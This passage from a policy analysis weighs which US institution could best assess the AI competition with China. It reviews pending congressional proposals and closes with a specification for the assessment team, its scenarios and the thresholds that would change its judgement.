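| Proposal | Author of the report | Coverage of the United States | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husted–Warner bill | Commerce and State | Comparison "where applicable" | Not law |
| House spending bill | State | Comparison of AI systems and safety | Not law |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Pentagon leaders | Military use and policy | Law, report due 31 January 2027 |
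| Harrigan amendment | Pentagon's AI office | Readiness for advanced AI | Not law |

Of these, only the steering committee is legally required to report. The others depend on bills that Congress had not yet finished. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a December proposal to fund the government, would fund Congress, military construction and veterans for the full year, but would extend temporary funding for most other departments until 19 March 2027. If the State Department's bill became law on that day, its AI report would be due in mid-September. The present Congress ends in early January, so the next one would have to start over to pass any unfinished bill.

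The fiscal 2027 defence bill would be the easiest way to turn some of these ideas into law, because Congress passes such a bill nearly every year. This year's bill has been unusually contentious. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate text that had passed only in committee. In early December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* still listed no text agreed between the two chambers.

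Representative Pat Harrigan's proposed amendment to that bill, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create a cell in the Pentagon's AI office to track Chinese progress towards AGI and military AI. The cell would get secret reporting from the CIA and other agencies, keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes and the people who run them, and produce a classified assessment at least once a year. The AI office would also run wargames about advanced AI.

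Harrigan's staffing rules are more specific than anything in the other proposals. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and they could work at leading AI companies for at least 90 days at a time. The cell would also need experts on the Chinese military. But it would mainly study the adversary, and would have to recommend countermeasures and changes to export controls. The wargames would bring in the American side, but only if somebody used their results to revise the cell's assessments.

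### Who should do the work

An assessor needs to be independent of the people whose programmes it studies, have access to both sides' secrets, and work fast enough to report before the facts change. No existing institution is strong in all three.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, closed and then restored in 2025, has the right tradition and could get both American military plans and foreign intelligence. Its independence depends on the secretary of defense, who can close it. The current secretary, Hegseth, has also taken a position on a question the office would need to study. In January 2026 he told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. If the office found the opposite, it would contradict the official it reports to. The office might also struggle to get secrets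 from companies. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February, and a company in a dispute with the department is unlikely to volunteer information to it.

The White House could order every department to cooperate, which no single department can do. But Bracken thinks neither the White House nor the National Security Council is suited to long-term assessment, because their staff spend their time coordinating the daily work of government. He quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that short-term thinking always drives out long-term strategy. Marshall's slow progress at the NSC before 1973 supports Bracken's view. An AI assessor there would probably spend much of the week on immediate matters such as chip licences.

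The intelligence agencies know most about China and have no weapons programmes to defend. By custom they don't assess the American side, but Congress could tell them to assess American AI too. The custom has a good reason, because officials who judge American companies and forces soon become involved in domestic quarrels. Companies would also be wary of giving them their secrets. Joint estimates can be slow, because many agencies have to agree on the text.

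The Commerce Department already has two of the necessary capabilities. CAISI tests American and Chinese models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security receives applications to export chips. The bureau also runs the export controls, so under the Senate bill the department would be assessing its own work. Commerce is best placed to collect facts about models and chips, but someone outside the department should judge whether the controls are succeeding.

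An outside body such as RAND or SCSP could work quickly, publish its findings and disagree with officials, but it would depend on its funders. Access to secret information is the greater difficulty, since RAND had close links to the Air Force and still misjudged the bombers. Its analysts had some secret information, which may have made them and their readers overconfident.

Britain's Ministry of Defence announced an Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in 2021 to serve the defence secretary. Its "challenge" work tests the ministry's own ideas through wargames and teams assigned to argue against them. An American assessor of AI could borrow this practice by giving a few people full access to the evidence and asking them to write the best case that the draft assessment is wrong. The British office would be less suitable as the main assessor. It has less at stake in Washington's quarrels,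 but Britain depends on the United States for much of its intelligence and most of its frontier models, and it is on the American side in this competition.

The best arrangement would probably be a small team in the Pentagon's restored office, with Commerce collecting data from American AI companies and the intelligence agencies lending staff. Congress should set in law the director's term, budget and right to see the secretary, which would make the office harder to close after an unwelcome finding. An outside body should publish an unclassified version of the assessment and track the accuracy of its forecasts. The main objection is that a Pentagon office would pay too much attention to war and too little to factories, schools and hospitals. Civilian staff and civilian objectives would reduce that risk but not remove it. If the secretary would not accept such an office, a commission appointed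 by Congress would be the next best choice, though it would need its own legal right to classified information.

The speed of AI progress is a reason not to rely on any report that takes 180 days. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.8-fold in six months. Assessors would need to keep testing models while they wrote, and to treat chips and organisations, which change more slowly, as the stable part of the work.

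### A specification

1. Question: how will the AI balance between China and the United States, together with the partners that supply its chips, change over the next two, ten and twenty years, and what could either side do to change it?

2. Objectives: give a separate judgement on leading in frontier models and automated research, on prevailing in cyber operations and a war over Taiwan, on using AI cheaply throughout the economy, and on getting other countries to build on one's technology. Say how much each government seems to want each of these. Report each side's own position as well as the lead, so that dangers common to both do not drop out.

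3. Team: about fifteen people, including engineers who have trained large models, specialists in chips and electricity, Chinese-speaking experts on the party, local government and the army, serving officers, an economist and a wargame designer. At least two members should be able to see all the relevant intelligence and company data. Three others should do nothing but challenge the drafts. Nobody should assess a company in which they have a financial interest.

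4. Data: everything in the table of data needs above, with a range for each uncertain figure and the name of whoever could narrow it. Before each report, holders of secrets should state whether they know anything that would change its conclusions.

5. Scenarios: begin with what happens if present trends continue and nobody acts, a question Bracken recommends asking of one's own organisation. Then combine tighter and looser chip controls with faster and slower Chinese progress, which gives four cases. Add automated research at one company, slow adoption in both countries, a blockade of Taiwan and an AI accident that harms both sides. Play each through at least a move, a response and a counter-response.

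6. Updates: test new models within weeks of release, revise the figures for chips and computing power every six months, and review organisations, military use and the overall judgement once a year. A finding that crosses one of the thresholds below should lead to an immediate review.

7. Findings that would change the judgement: start from the view that the United States leads in frontier models and compute, that China leads in electricity and manufacturing, and that neither lead settles the whole contest. The thresholds in the table are suggestions. The team should agree on its own before the data arrive, so that nobody can move them afterwards to protect a conclusion.

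| Finding | Latest evidence | Threshold | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of computing power, compared with Nvidia's | Under 4% in 2026 | Over 15% | China could start to use its spare electricity for AI, and the chip controls would matter less |
| Gap between the best models, including unreleased ones | Unknown; 4.4 to 5.3 months for released models in July 2026 | Under 2 months or over 12 | The American lead would be too short to use, or long enough to affect a crisis |
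| Speed of research at a leading company | Companies' evidence conflicts | Three times the old pace for six months | The lead in models could outweigh slower adoption |
| Share of suitable work in which each economy uses AI | Surveys disagree | One country at twice the other's share for two years | Wider use could outweigh better models |
| Location of China's best chips | Spread among several companies | Most of them in one project | Beijing would probably be pursuing AGI in earnest |
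| Chinese military use | Little public evidence | Commanders rely on AI in several large exercises | Estimates for a war over Taiwan would need revision |
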